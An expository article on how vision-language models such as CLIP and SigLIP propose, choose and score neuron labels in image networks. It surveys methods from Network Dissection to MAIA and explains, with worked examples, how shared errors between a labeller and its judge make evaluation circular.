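# Vision-language models as judges of neuron labels, and the problem of circular evaluation

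## Neurons, labels and image-text models

Neuron labelling is part of interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An image network contains thousands of units that respond strongly to some pictures and weakly to others, and researchers describe each unit with a short text such as "stripes" or "spider web". At first, people wrote these descriptions or annotated the images used to produce them. Since about 2022, researchers have used models trained on images paired with text for much of this work, including proposing labels, choosing among them and scoring the result. This makes it feasible to label whole networks, but a high score may not show that a label is accurate, because the model that produced the label and the model that scored it can misread images in the same way.

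### What a label claims

In this literature, "neuron" broadly means any unit of a network that gives one number for each image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term for ordinary neurons, channels of convolutional networks and features of sparse autoencoders. A channel slides a small learned filter across the image, producing a grid of numbers called an activation map. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes the mean of this grid to get a single number. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

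*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit of the kind researchers hope to find. The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields, hangars and runways. Its training data had no label for aeroplanes as objects, but unit 150 fires much more strongly on aeroplanes than on other things. On ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, a threshold on the unit's peak activation alone distinguished aeroplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

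To study a neuron, researchers run a fixed collection of images, called the probing set, through the network and record the neuron's activation for each image. For n images, this gives a list of n numbers called the activation vector *a*. This takes little compute because a single pass of each image through the network gives the activations of every neuron.

A label is a claim about this whole list. Oikarinen and colleagues say a good label describes which images make the neuron fire strongly and which do not. Their toy example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a neuron fires on only the first three, someone who looks at just those will find "animal" as good a label as "pet". The other three show that "pet" is better, because they are animals that don't make the neuron fire.

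### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the first automatic method in *Network Dissection*. They merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden, in which most images are annotated at the pixel level. Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can belong to several concepts, so a dark pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

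The method treats each channel as if its job were to outline a concept, and measures how well it does so. For each channel, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the annotations and kept the regions above that level, which gives a yes-or-no mask M(x) for every image x. The annotations give a second mask, L(x), marking where the concept appears. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two:

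IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images annotated for that category of concept. A channel counts as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the one with the highest IoU becomes the label.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the neuron's small mask keeps scores low. The mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, so its score against a concept that fills 5% of the image area cannot exceed 0.1, even if the whole mask falls inside the concept. The aeroplane unit scored 0.09, under a slightly looser mask. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

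Paid online raters then saw 15 images with the neuron's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, against 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The method did poorly in the first layer because Broden's colours and textures matched good descriptions for only a minority of the neurons there.

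The method's main limit is that a neuron cannot score well if Broden lacks the concept it responds to, however recognisable that concept is. Oikarinen and Weng point out that adding a concept means paying people to mark it pixel by pixel. Having people describe the neurons directly does not solve the problem either, since Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, judged that human evaluation does not scale to larger networks. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, calculate that checking one label for one neuron against every image in their probing set would cost about $600 with three raters per image. At that rate, checking one label for each of the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50, a standard test network, would cost more than $1.2 million.

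So researchers began to replace annotators with models. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects and parts in an image, to test neurons against 1,825 concepts on images that nobody had annotated. The model was far from perfect, with a mean IoU against human annotations of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, and any mistake it made affected the neurons' scores. Its vocabulary was still fixed, since it could outline only what it had learned from annotated data.

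### CLIP and SigLIP

Image-text models removed the fixed vocabulary. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. CLIP measures how well a picture and a phrase fit by the cosine similarity *s* of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

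Training works on batches of N pairs. The model computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N in all, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768 that makes more than a billion comparisons per step. For an image i, the similarities become probabilities over the texts in the batch,

p(text j | image i) = exp(t · s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(t · s(i, k))

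where t is a scale factor that the model learns. The training loss penalises a low probability for the true text, and a matching term does the same for the true image given a text. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the network predict the exact words of each caption. They dropped the idea because it learned too slowly. Matching whole texts to images is an easier task, and it made training several times more efficient.

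After training, CLIP can test an image against any phrase. Given the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it picked the right one for 76.2% of images without having used any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Wording matters because a single word can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine, "boxer" a dog and an athlete), and single words are rare in the training texts. Adding "A photo of a" before each class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Neuron labels are mostly one or two words long, so they have the same problem.

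SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, keeps the two encoders and changes the loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, turn each image-text pair into a yes-or-no question of its own:

p(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t · s(i, j) + b)))

The extra term b is a learned offset. It starts at −10 because nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatched, so the model should initially assign a low probability to every pair. CLIP's probability for a text depends on the other texts it is compared with, so a photo of a wolf will be labelled "dog" if the only alternative is "car". SigLIP scores each image-text pair independently, which suits neuron scoring, where the task is to rate how far each image contains a given concept.

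SigLIP's successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), adds training in captioning and locating objects. At one common model size, accuracy on ImageNet rises from 68.3% for CLIP to 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2. All three were trained on online images and their accompanying text, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still calls this kind of two-encoder training the dominant paradigm.

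### Captioning models

An image-text model can only rate a phrase that someone gives it, while a captioning model writes the phrase itself. Early captioning systems turned the image into a vector and produced a caption from it word by word (see the survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications*, 2025). Current ones attach an image encoder to a large language model. In the usual design, described in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), the encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connecting network maps these into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model then writes text about them. Such a model can take several images at once and follow an instruction, for example to name what the images have in common.

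A captioning model's image encoder often comes from an image-text model. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), Qwen3-VL uses the encoder from SigLIP 2, and the older LLaVA-1.5 uses the one from CLIP. A captioning model and an image-text model may therefore share an image encoder even if they have different names and makers.

### Comparing two vectors

To test a label, researchers need a second list, the concept vector *c*, alongside *a*. It records how far the labelled concept is present in each image in the probing set, often as a number between 0 and 1. These values can come from people's ratings, a dataset's annotations, or a model's estimates of how well the label fits each image. Researchers can also generate new images from the label and count them as containing the concept.

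Oikarinen and colleagues went through 19 studies and found that almost every published evaluation, however different it looks, is a function of *a* and *c*. Their six pictures show how this works. The neuron's vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which overlaps with it in two places out of three, an IoU of 0.67. "Animal" is present in all six pictures and scores 0.5, while "pet" matches exactly and scores 1. Where the numbers are graded, a common choice is Pearson's correlation:

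ρ(a, c) = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − mean(a)) (cᵢ − mean(c)) / (sd(a) · sd(c))

Here sd is the standard deviation. The result is 1 when the neuron's activation rises exactly linearly with the presence of the concept, and near 0 when the two have no linear relation. When a model supplies *c*, the result is called the simulation correlation. The formula takes *c* as given, so a high value means that the neuron's activation closely tracks the values a person or model supplied for *c*.

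### Proposing, choosing and scoring

Models can now propose candidate labels, choose one for a given neuron, and score the choice. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model for each of these three jobs. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose concepts and an image generator to draw each one, then chooses between them based on how the neuron responds to the images.

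| Work | Source of candidates | How the label is chosen | How the label is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Broden's vocabulary | Overlap with people's annotations | Paid raters |
| Oikarinen and Weng | 20,000 common English words | CLIP | Known class names of output neurons; paid raters |
| Bouanani and colleagues | InternVL, a captioning model | A CLIP model | SigLIP; generated images |
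| Zaigrajew and colleagues | Llama 3.1, a language model | Neuron's response to generated images | SigLIP; generated images |

Errors can occur at each step. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the images that activate the neuron most may contain cats, and a model given only those images may well produce the label "cat".

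A person doing the scoring would once have caught this, but models increasingly do that job too. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, used a language model for every interpretability rating. *PriCBMs* (2026), on concepts for recognising private content in photographs, averages the ratings of three commercial models to rely less on any one of them.

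*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, shows how far such a judge can differ from people. In one experiment, the generated pictures included 114 stick-like objects that human annotators no longer recognised as baseball bats. A vision-language model called 53 of them clear bats. Across that experiment, the model agreed with the annotators on 49% of images, while the annotators agreed with one another on 79%. This had a limited effect on the study's conclusions. Every comparison kept the same direction with the model's labels, but one gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

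A judge's errors do the most harm when the labeller makes them too. An evaluation is circular when a label's score depends on the same model, or the same errors, that produced the label. A wrong label can then get a high score, and a second judge with the same errors would also score it highly.

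## How models propose and choose labels

Whether a labeller and a judge make the same errors depends on which pretrained models the labeller uses, and at which steps. Even a CLIP model that doesn't propose or choose words can determine which images the other models receive or which neurons get a label at all.

### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng) relies on a single pretrained model, CLIP. It needs no annotations and works with any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP computes the similarity of each image i and word m, which becomes the entry P(i, m) of a matrix P. Each column of P is the concept vector for one word. The network under study produces the activation vector *a*, and the neuron's label is the word whose column best matches *a*.

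The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how "best matches" is defined. Oikarinen and Weng tried four matching rules on the output neurons of ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the names of the classes. Plain cosine similarity between *a* and a column picked the exact class name for only 10% of neurons, averaged over four probing sets. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their best rule, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), reached 77%.

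SoftWPMI begins by turning each image's similarities into probabilities p(m | i) over the word list, with the same formula that CLIP uses in training and the scale factor t set to 10. Now suppose that some set B contains exactly the images that show the neuron's concept. The probability that word m describes all of them is the product of p(m | i) over B. Nobody knows which images belong in B, so each image gets a membership probability uᵢ. With probability uᵢ the image is in B and multiplies the product by p(m | i). Otherwise it multiplies the product by 1, which changes nothing. The expected factor is therefore 1 + uᵢ(p(m | i) − 1), and adding up the logarithms gives the word's fit:

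fit(m) = Σᵢ log(1 + uᵢ · (p(m | i) − 1))

Oikarinen and Weng set u to 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, let it fall in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others. A word such as "animal" may fit the top images of many neurons, so the final score subtracts how well the word fits the layer as a whole:

score(m) = fit(m) − λ · log(average of exp(fit(m)) over the layer's neurons)

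Here λ is 1. The activation vector affects the fit only through the ranking of those 100 images, and everything else in the score comes from CLIP.

In a small example with invented numbers, a neuron responds to spider webs, the vocabulary consists of "web" and "spider", and the probing set has three images. The top two images get memberships of 0.998 and 0.97.

| Image | Activation | u | P for "web" | P for "spider" | p("web") | p("spider") |
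|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in its web | 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Web covered in dew | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Spider on a leaf | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

For "web", the factors from the two top images are 0.38 and 0.74, and their product is 0.28. For "spider", the factors are 0.62 and 0.29, and their product is 0.18. If both words fit the rest of the layer equally well, the neuron gets the label "web".

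If CLIP linked webs so closely with spiders that the similarity between the dewy web and "spider" were 0.28 instead of 0.20, the products would be 0.21 for "web" and 0.29 for "spider". The label would change to "spider" even though the neuron had not changed. The picture of the spider on a leaf is evidence against that label, because it shows a spider and hardly activates the neuron, but its membership is 0, so it doesn't affect the fit.

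CLIP can even make up for images that the probing set lacks. Using only the CIFAR-100 training set, which contains no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of ResNet-50's 118 dog-breed output neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It correctly labelled two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably these pictures were slightly closer to "heron" in CLIP's vector space than the top images of other neurons were, and subtracting the layer average let this small difference decide the label. CLIP-Dissect can therefore assign a label that no image in the probing set illustrates. Researchers can check such a label against the class name for an output neuron, but not for a neuron inside the network.

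The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that it works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and they expect trouble with specialised material such as astronomical images. It also ignores where in the image the neuron fires, which makes low-level patterns harder to label. They point out that a better image-text model can replace CLIP without any other change, but the labels would then depend on the new model's errors.

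### MILAN

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used nearly the same formula without CLIP. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by a set E of its 15 top-activating images, with the regions where it fires highlighted. It then searches for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The difference is the weighted pointwise mutual information between the description and the images, with λ set to 0.2.

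Both probabilities concern what people would write, so Hernandez and colleagues needed human-written descriptions. Existing caption datasets describe the overall scene in one picture, while a neuron may respond to something like the top edges of horizontal objects. The researchers therefore built a new dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, which covers about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. For each neuron, three paid online workers described what its highlighted regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions. A captioning model trained on this data estimates p(d | E), and a small language model trained on the text alone estimates p(d). For a new neuron, the captioning model generates 50 likely descriptions and the formula picks one.

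MILAN subtracts λ · log p(d) because people often describe neurons accurately but too generally. For example, workers wrote "text" for an AlexNet neuron that responds to text on screens. The subtraction lowers the score of phrases that people use for many neurons. On each of four networks left out of training, it brought MILAN's labels closer to people's descriptions, raising BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, by 0.01 to 0.08.

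MILAN has other limits that the formula can't correct. The workers saw only strongly activating regions, so they couldn't tell when a label such as "animal" was too broad. The captioning model learned from seven networks and does worse on unfamiliar ones. It scored 0.27 when trained on neurons from image generators and applied to classifiers. When it was tested on unseen neurons from a network it had trained on, its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Hernandez and colleagues report that it described brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes described the background instead of the highlighted region.

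MILAN is a crude labeller, but it has an advantage in avoiding circularity. Its mistakes come from the workers and from a small captioning model trained on what they wrote, so there is less reason to expect a CLIP or SigLIP judge to repeat them than to repeat the mistakes of a labeller that, like the judge, was trained on web images and their captions.

### FALCON

CLIP-Dissect and MILAN both describe a neuron from its strongest responses. One way to improve on this is to add images that resemble the top-activating ones but don't activate the neuron. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, a method that uses this comparison, and applies it mainly to the last layer before a network's output.

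FALCON crops each strongly activating image to the region that most affects the neuron. CLIP compares the crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and the five closest captions become the image's description. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in these captions are the candidate labels, apart from general words such as "photo". The score of a word w is

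score(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

where n is the number of strongly activating images, and s(i, j) is CLIP's similarity between image i and caption j. The maximum covers only the captions of image i that contain the word, and an image without such a caption counts as 0.

One neuron in the study responds to komondors, large dogs with white, corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". To find out which words matter, Kalibhat and colleagues looked for images on which this neuron was below its average while the other neurons in the layer responded much as they did to the komondors. CLIP found captions for these images too, and they again included "white" and "dog", so FALCON discarded those two words and kept the other four.

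The search for comparison images uses only the network under study, so CLIP's errors can't affect which images it finds. But CLIP also captions those images, so its errors can affect which words FALCON discards. Bouanani and colleagues also object that FALCON either keeps or drops each word, so a partly relevant word disappears completely.

FALCON leaves most neurons without a label. Kalibhat and colleagues required a neuron to have more than ten strongly activating images, and only about 20% of neurons in the layer did. Some of those still responded to images with nothing obvious in common. One neuron fired for rockets and morel mushrooms, and another for fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. The images that strongly activated both neurons showed only morel textures. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore moved from single neurons to groups that fire together, which let them describe a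 much larger part of the layer.

CLIP also determines which groups get labels. A group counts as interpretable if its images are similar enough to one another in CLIP's vector space. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron labels, gives the threshold in the original code as 0.8. If the images in a group share something that CLIP barely represents, the group fails this test and never gets a label. Any later evaluation of FALCON's labels covers only groups whose images CLIP already rates as similar, which could make the method look better than it would on a random sample.

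### SemanticLens and Contrastive Semantic Projection

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP's vectors directly instead of captions. The method crops a neuron's top-activating images to the relevant regions, converts each crop into a CLIP vector, and averages the vectors to represent the neuron. Using more than about 30 images made little difference. The method then scores each phrase in a given list by the similarity between its text vector and this average, minus the similarity for an empty template (the standard wording around a label, without the label). The highest-scoring phrase becomes the label, but if no phrase passes a threshold, the neuron stays unlabelled. The same vectors can also be used to find neurons that match a given phrase.

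Averaging removes background details that vary from image to image, but it keeps anything that appears in most of them. For the carton neuron, whose top images often include cats, the average contains a large share of "cat".

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), by Bouanani and colleagues, extends SemanticLens to deal with this. For each top-activating image, it takes the most similar image by CLIP's measure among those that activate the neuron less than average. In the carton example, this will often be a cat without a carton. Write x for the CLIP vector of the top image and y for that of its partner, both of length 1. CSP replaces x with

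v = x − γ · ⟨x, y⟩ · y

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. With γ = 0 nothing changes. With γ = 1, v contains nothing in the direction of y. CSP then adds up the vectors v, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron more, and compares the sum with the text vector of each candidate.

Suppose, for simplicity, that "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, that x is 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, and that y is pure cat. Without the correction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Since ⟨x, y⟩ is 0.8, setting γ to 1 removes the cat part and leaves 0.6 carton. Setting γ to 0.5 leaves 0.6 carton + 0.4 cat, which is enough for "carton" to win.

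Something similar happened with a real sparse-autoencoder feature. Nearly all of its top images showed spiders, but the fifth-strongest showed a web with no spider. The methods without comparison images gave the feature labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". CSP, whose comparison images contained insects and spiders but no webs, chose "spider web".

The correction can also go too far. Another feature responded to elephants, and SemanticLens labelled it correctly. Its comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat, so subtracting them removed much of the vector's association with animals. With γ = 1, the best-matching candidate was "elephant tree", a plant. Bouanani and colleagues note that the plant's name contains the animal's name, which suggests that the match came from the label's wording, not the tree's appearance. With γ = 0.5, the method chose "African elephant".

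Unlike FALCON, CSP uses CLIP to find the comparison images. This causes problems when a neuron responds to something that CLIP barely represents, because a top image and its comparison image then have almost the same vector. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, with a CLIP model specialised in such images, the average similarity between top images and comparison images was 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction (γ = 1) leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original, and CSP did worse with this setting than with γ = 0.5.

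Bouanani and colleagues also point out a problem with the carton example. If the neuron responds to cats in cartons rather than to cartons in general, the comparison images will again be cats without cartons. CSP will subtract the cat and may return "carton", which is wrong in this case.

Comparison images also help models propose labels. Bouanani and colleagues gave the captioning model InternVL one grid of nine strongly activating images and one grid of nine comparison images, and asked what was present only in the activating ones. Adding the comparison grid raised the number of different labels from 390 to 529, across 200 features with three proposals each. One feature had activating images of women in various settings and comparison images mostly of men. The labels proposed from both grids consistently mentioned women, while those based on the activating images alone tended to describe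 the activity. On the skin images, InternVL's suggestions were too generic to be useful, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 instead.

### Linear Explanations

A more thorough remedy is to fit the label to all the images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, began by measuring how much the top images matter. They set the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. On average, the 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the 15 that MILAN uses accounted for 0.26%. The top tenth of all images accounted for 31%. Those 100 images are 0.2% of the set, so strongly activating images matter more than others, but a label based on them alone leaves out most of what the neuron does.

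Their method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation on image i = w₁ · c₁(i) + w₂ · c₂(i) + …

Each c(i) is the probability that the concept is present in image i. In the spider example, suppose "web" is present in the first two images and "spider" in the first and third. The activations 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 are then exactly 0.8 × web + 0.1 × spider. The image of the spider on the leaf now counts, and its low activation keeps the weight of "spider" low.

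The concept vectors can come from a dataset's own annotations, without an image-text model. Oikarinen and Weng call this the ideal case, but few datasets have annotations for every concept of interest. The alternative is to estimate the probabilities with SigLIP, which is suitable because it scores each concept independently and most images contain several. Oikarinen and Weng kept SigLIP's formula but reset its two constants, the scale factor and the offset, so that the estimates agreed as closely as possible with ImageNet's class labels and broader categories such as "dog" or "animal". This brings the estimates closer to human judgements overall. But the same two constants apply to every concept and image, so they can't change the order in which SigLIP ranks images for a concept. If it ranks a dewy web above a real spider for "spider", it will still do so after calibration.

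Oikarinen and Weng find the weights using 70% of the probing images and keep the rest for tuning and testing. They fit a regression that penalizes large weights, which sets most weights to zero. A search then tries the ten available concepts with the highest weights, adds the one that most improves the prediction, and repeats. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would improve the prediction too little.

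Using the full range of activations can reveal roles that don't appear in a neuron's top images. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, which a method that looks only at the top images would miss.

It also protects against some of the image-text model's errors. If SigLIP wrongly detects a spider in the dewy web, the best fit in the example becomes 0.75 × web + 0.1 × spider, and "web" still has by far the larger weight. The same kind of error changed the label under CLIP-Dissect. But if SigLIP detects both a web and a spider in all three images, the two concept vectors are identical, and fitting cannot distinguish the two words.

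### Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA

The methods so far, apart from MILAN and the InternVL step in CSP, choose from existing words or captions. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, use general-purpose models to write new labels. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, adds crops of the most active regions to the probing set and gives each top-activating image to BLIP, a captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo then writes five candidate labels that summarise what the captions have in common. GPT-3.5 receives only text, so it cannot directly recover a detail that BLIP left out. If BLIP writes "a spider" for every picture of a spider in a web, the candidates will probably be about spiders.

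The last step can catch some of these mistakes by testing the candidates on the neuron itself. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws ten pictures for each candidate, and Bai and colleagues feed them all to the network under study. Candidates whose pictures activate the neuron most rank highest. If pictures of spiders without webs leave the neuron inactive, "spider" drops in the ranking. However, the final score multiplies this ranking by CLIP's average similarity between the generated pictures and the neuron's original top images, so how CLIP compares the pictures also affects a candidate's score. If all five candidates are wrong, this step can only select the best of the wrong labels.

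*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to reject labels. The method skips neurons whose strongest responses are not much higher than their typical response. For each remaining neuron, it clusters the images that activate the neuron most, and CLIP proposes two labels per cluster from a fixed list. The method then generates pictures of each label and measures how often they activate the neuron. For one neuron, CLIP proposed "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the coat activated the neuron 98% of the time and pictures of the beards 26%, so the method dropped "small round beards". LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, runs a similar test in a loop, with a language model revising its proposals after each round.

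*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, in which GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, runs experiments to describe a neuron. GPT-4V writes short programs that call a set of tools, and it uses the results to choose its next experiment. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, or edit existing ones, and it gets the neuron's activation for each image. In one experiment it compared images of bow ties on pets with images of bow ties on children, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse. Finally, it writes a longer description and a short label.

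Editing an image is a more direct test than measuring a correlation, because an edit can change one thing and leave most of the image alone. But GPT-4V chooses which tests to run and interprets the results, and Shaham and colleagues found that it still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. As a partial safeguard, MAIA can use a new instance of GPT-4V, with no access to the earlier experiments, to describe the images. This keeps the earlier hypothesis from influencing the description, but the new instance is the same model, so it will tend to misread images in the same way.

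Running experiments for every neuron is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA, run with the newer and cheaper GPT-4o, cost about $65 for 100 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons in a vision transformer, a different type of image network. At the ResNet-50 rate, all 2,048 channels in the last block would cost about $1,300. The open models tried as replacements often failed to write working code or lost track of the images. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), a study of classifiers that rely on a small set of named concepts, MAIA is impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder but affordable once a selection step has reduced them to a handful.

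### Which model does which job

Seven of the nine methods below use CLIP or SigLIP, usually to choose the label. Linear Explanations does so only in its version without dataset annotations.

| Method | Source of candidates | Additional images | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | List of common English words | None | CLIP |
| MILAN | Captioning model trained on people's descriptions | None | The same captioning model and a language model, both trained on those descriptions |
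| FALCON | Web captions that CLIP matches to the images | Similar images with low activation, found through the network under study | CLIP, after removing words that also fit the additional images |
| SemanticLens | List of phrases | None | CLIP |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | List of phrases, with or without proposals from InternVL or GPT-5.2 | Similar images with low activation, found through CLIP | CLIP |
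| Linear Explanations | Dataset's concepts or a list of phrases | None, but uses the full activation range | Fit to the neuron's activations, with concept vectors from annotations or SigLIP |
| Describe-and-Dissect | BLIP's captions, summarised by GPT-3.5 | Pictures from Stable Diffusion | Neuron's response to the pictures, combined with CLIP's comparison of images |
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify | CLIP, from a list of phrases | Pictures from Stable Diffusion | CLIP's ranking, then the neuron's response to the pictures |
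| MAIA | GPT-4V | Generated and edited pictures | GPT-4V, based on the neuron's responses |

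## How shared errors make a score circular

Most of these labellers rely on CLIP or SigLIP, and one of the same two models often scores the finished label. How much this matters depends on which errors the judge makes and whether they correlate with the neuron's activations.

### The judge's error inside the score

Let *c* be the true concept vector and *e* the judge's error on each image. For yes-or-no judgements, *e* is −1 where the judge misses the concept, +1 where it reports a concept that isn't there, and 0 elsewhere. The judge supplies *c* + *e*, so the covariance, which is the top line of Pearson's formula, splits into two parts:

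cov(a, judged c) = cov(a, c) + cov(a, e)

Researchers want to know the first part. The second part is zero if the error is the same in every image, and close to zero if the errors are scattered at random over many images. Random errors still lower the correlation, because they make the judged vector noisier. Only errors that rise or fall with the neuron's activation can favour a wrong label.

Take the neuron that responds to cartons, with ten invented images:

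| Images | Neuron fires | Carton present | Cat present | Judge reports carton | Judge reports cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | No | No | No | No | No |

The true correlation with the neuron is 1.00 for "carton" and 0.58 for "cat". The judge is always right about cats but detects a carton only in image 4. For "carton", cov(a, c) is 0.24, but the three missed cartons are all in images where the neuron fires, so cov(a, e) is −0.18. Their sum is 0.06, which gives a correlation of 0.41. The correlation for "cat" stays at 0.58, so "cat" becomes the label. If researchers then use the same judge to score the label, the score is 0.58 again.

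That 0.58 is accurate, and careful human annotators would get the same figure for "cat". The judge made its mistake on the losing label, so checking only the winning label can't reveal it. In other cases the error inflates the winning label's score. If the judge also reported a cat in image 4, because it associates cartons with cats, "cat" would score 0.82.

Picking the label with the highest score favors labels whose scores were raised by such errors. Suppose two labels both have a true correlation of 0.5, and the judge's error independently moves each score up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. The winner's score will average 0.55. With ten such labels it will average almost 0.60, although every label's true correlation is still 0.5. CLIP-Dissect chooses among 20,000 words, so a word can easily win because of its error.

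Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a label on images that were not used to produce it. This removes chance error. If the judge missed a carton because of an odd crop, there is no reason to expect similar misses to match the neuron's activations in a new set of images. But a judge that overlooks cartons whenever a cat is sitting in them will do the same in new photographs. Ten new images with the same mix of contents would give 0.41 and 0.58 again, and a thousand would make the comparison look more precise, but it would still be wrong.

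A second judge helps to the extent that its errors differ. Write the first judge's error as s + u₁ and the second's as s + u₂, where s is the part they share. The second judge's score then contains

cov(a, c) + cov(a, s) + cov(a, u₂)

The first judge's own error u₁ is gone, but the shared error s remains. Averaging the two judges would halve u₁ and u₂ but leave s unchanged. The second judge doesn't need to be very good. In the example, a judge that detected the cartons in images 1 and 4 would give "carton" 0.61, just above the score for "cat". A judge that missed them, as the first did, would repeat the scores of 0.41 and 0.58, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

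### Four kinds of circularity

The simplest kind of circularity arises when one model both labels and scores, for example when CLIP rates labels that CLIP-Dissect chose. Any systematic error of that model can go undetected, including errors that no other model makes. The same problem arises in labeling the features of language models. *DECODE* (2026), a text-only study, notes that using one model as both explainer and scorer may introduce self-preference bias, and argues that its scores are less exposed because they come from classification tasks. That format may stop a model from rewarding its own style, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also on text, uses a better design, in which two models from different companies each write descriptions and test the other's. This may reveal errors that only one of them makes.

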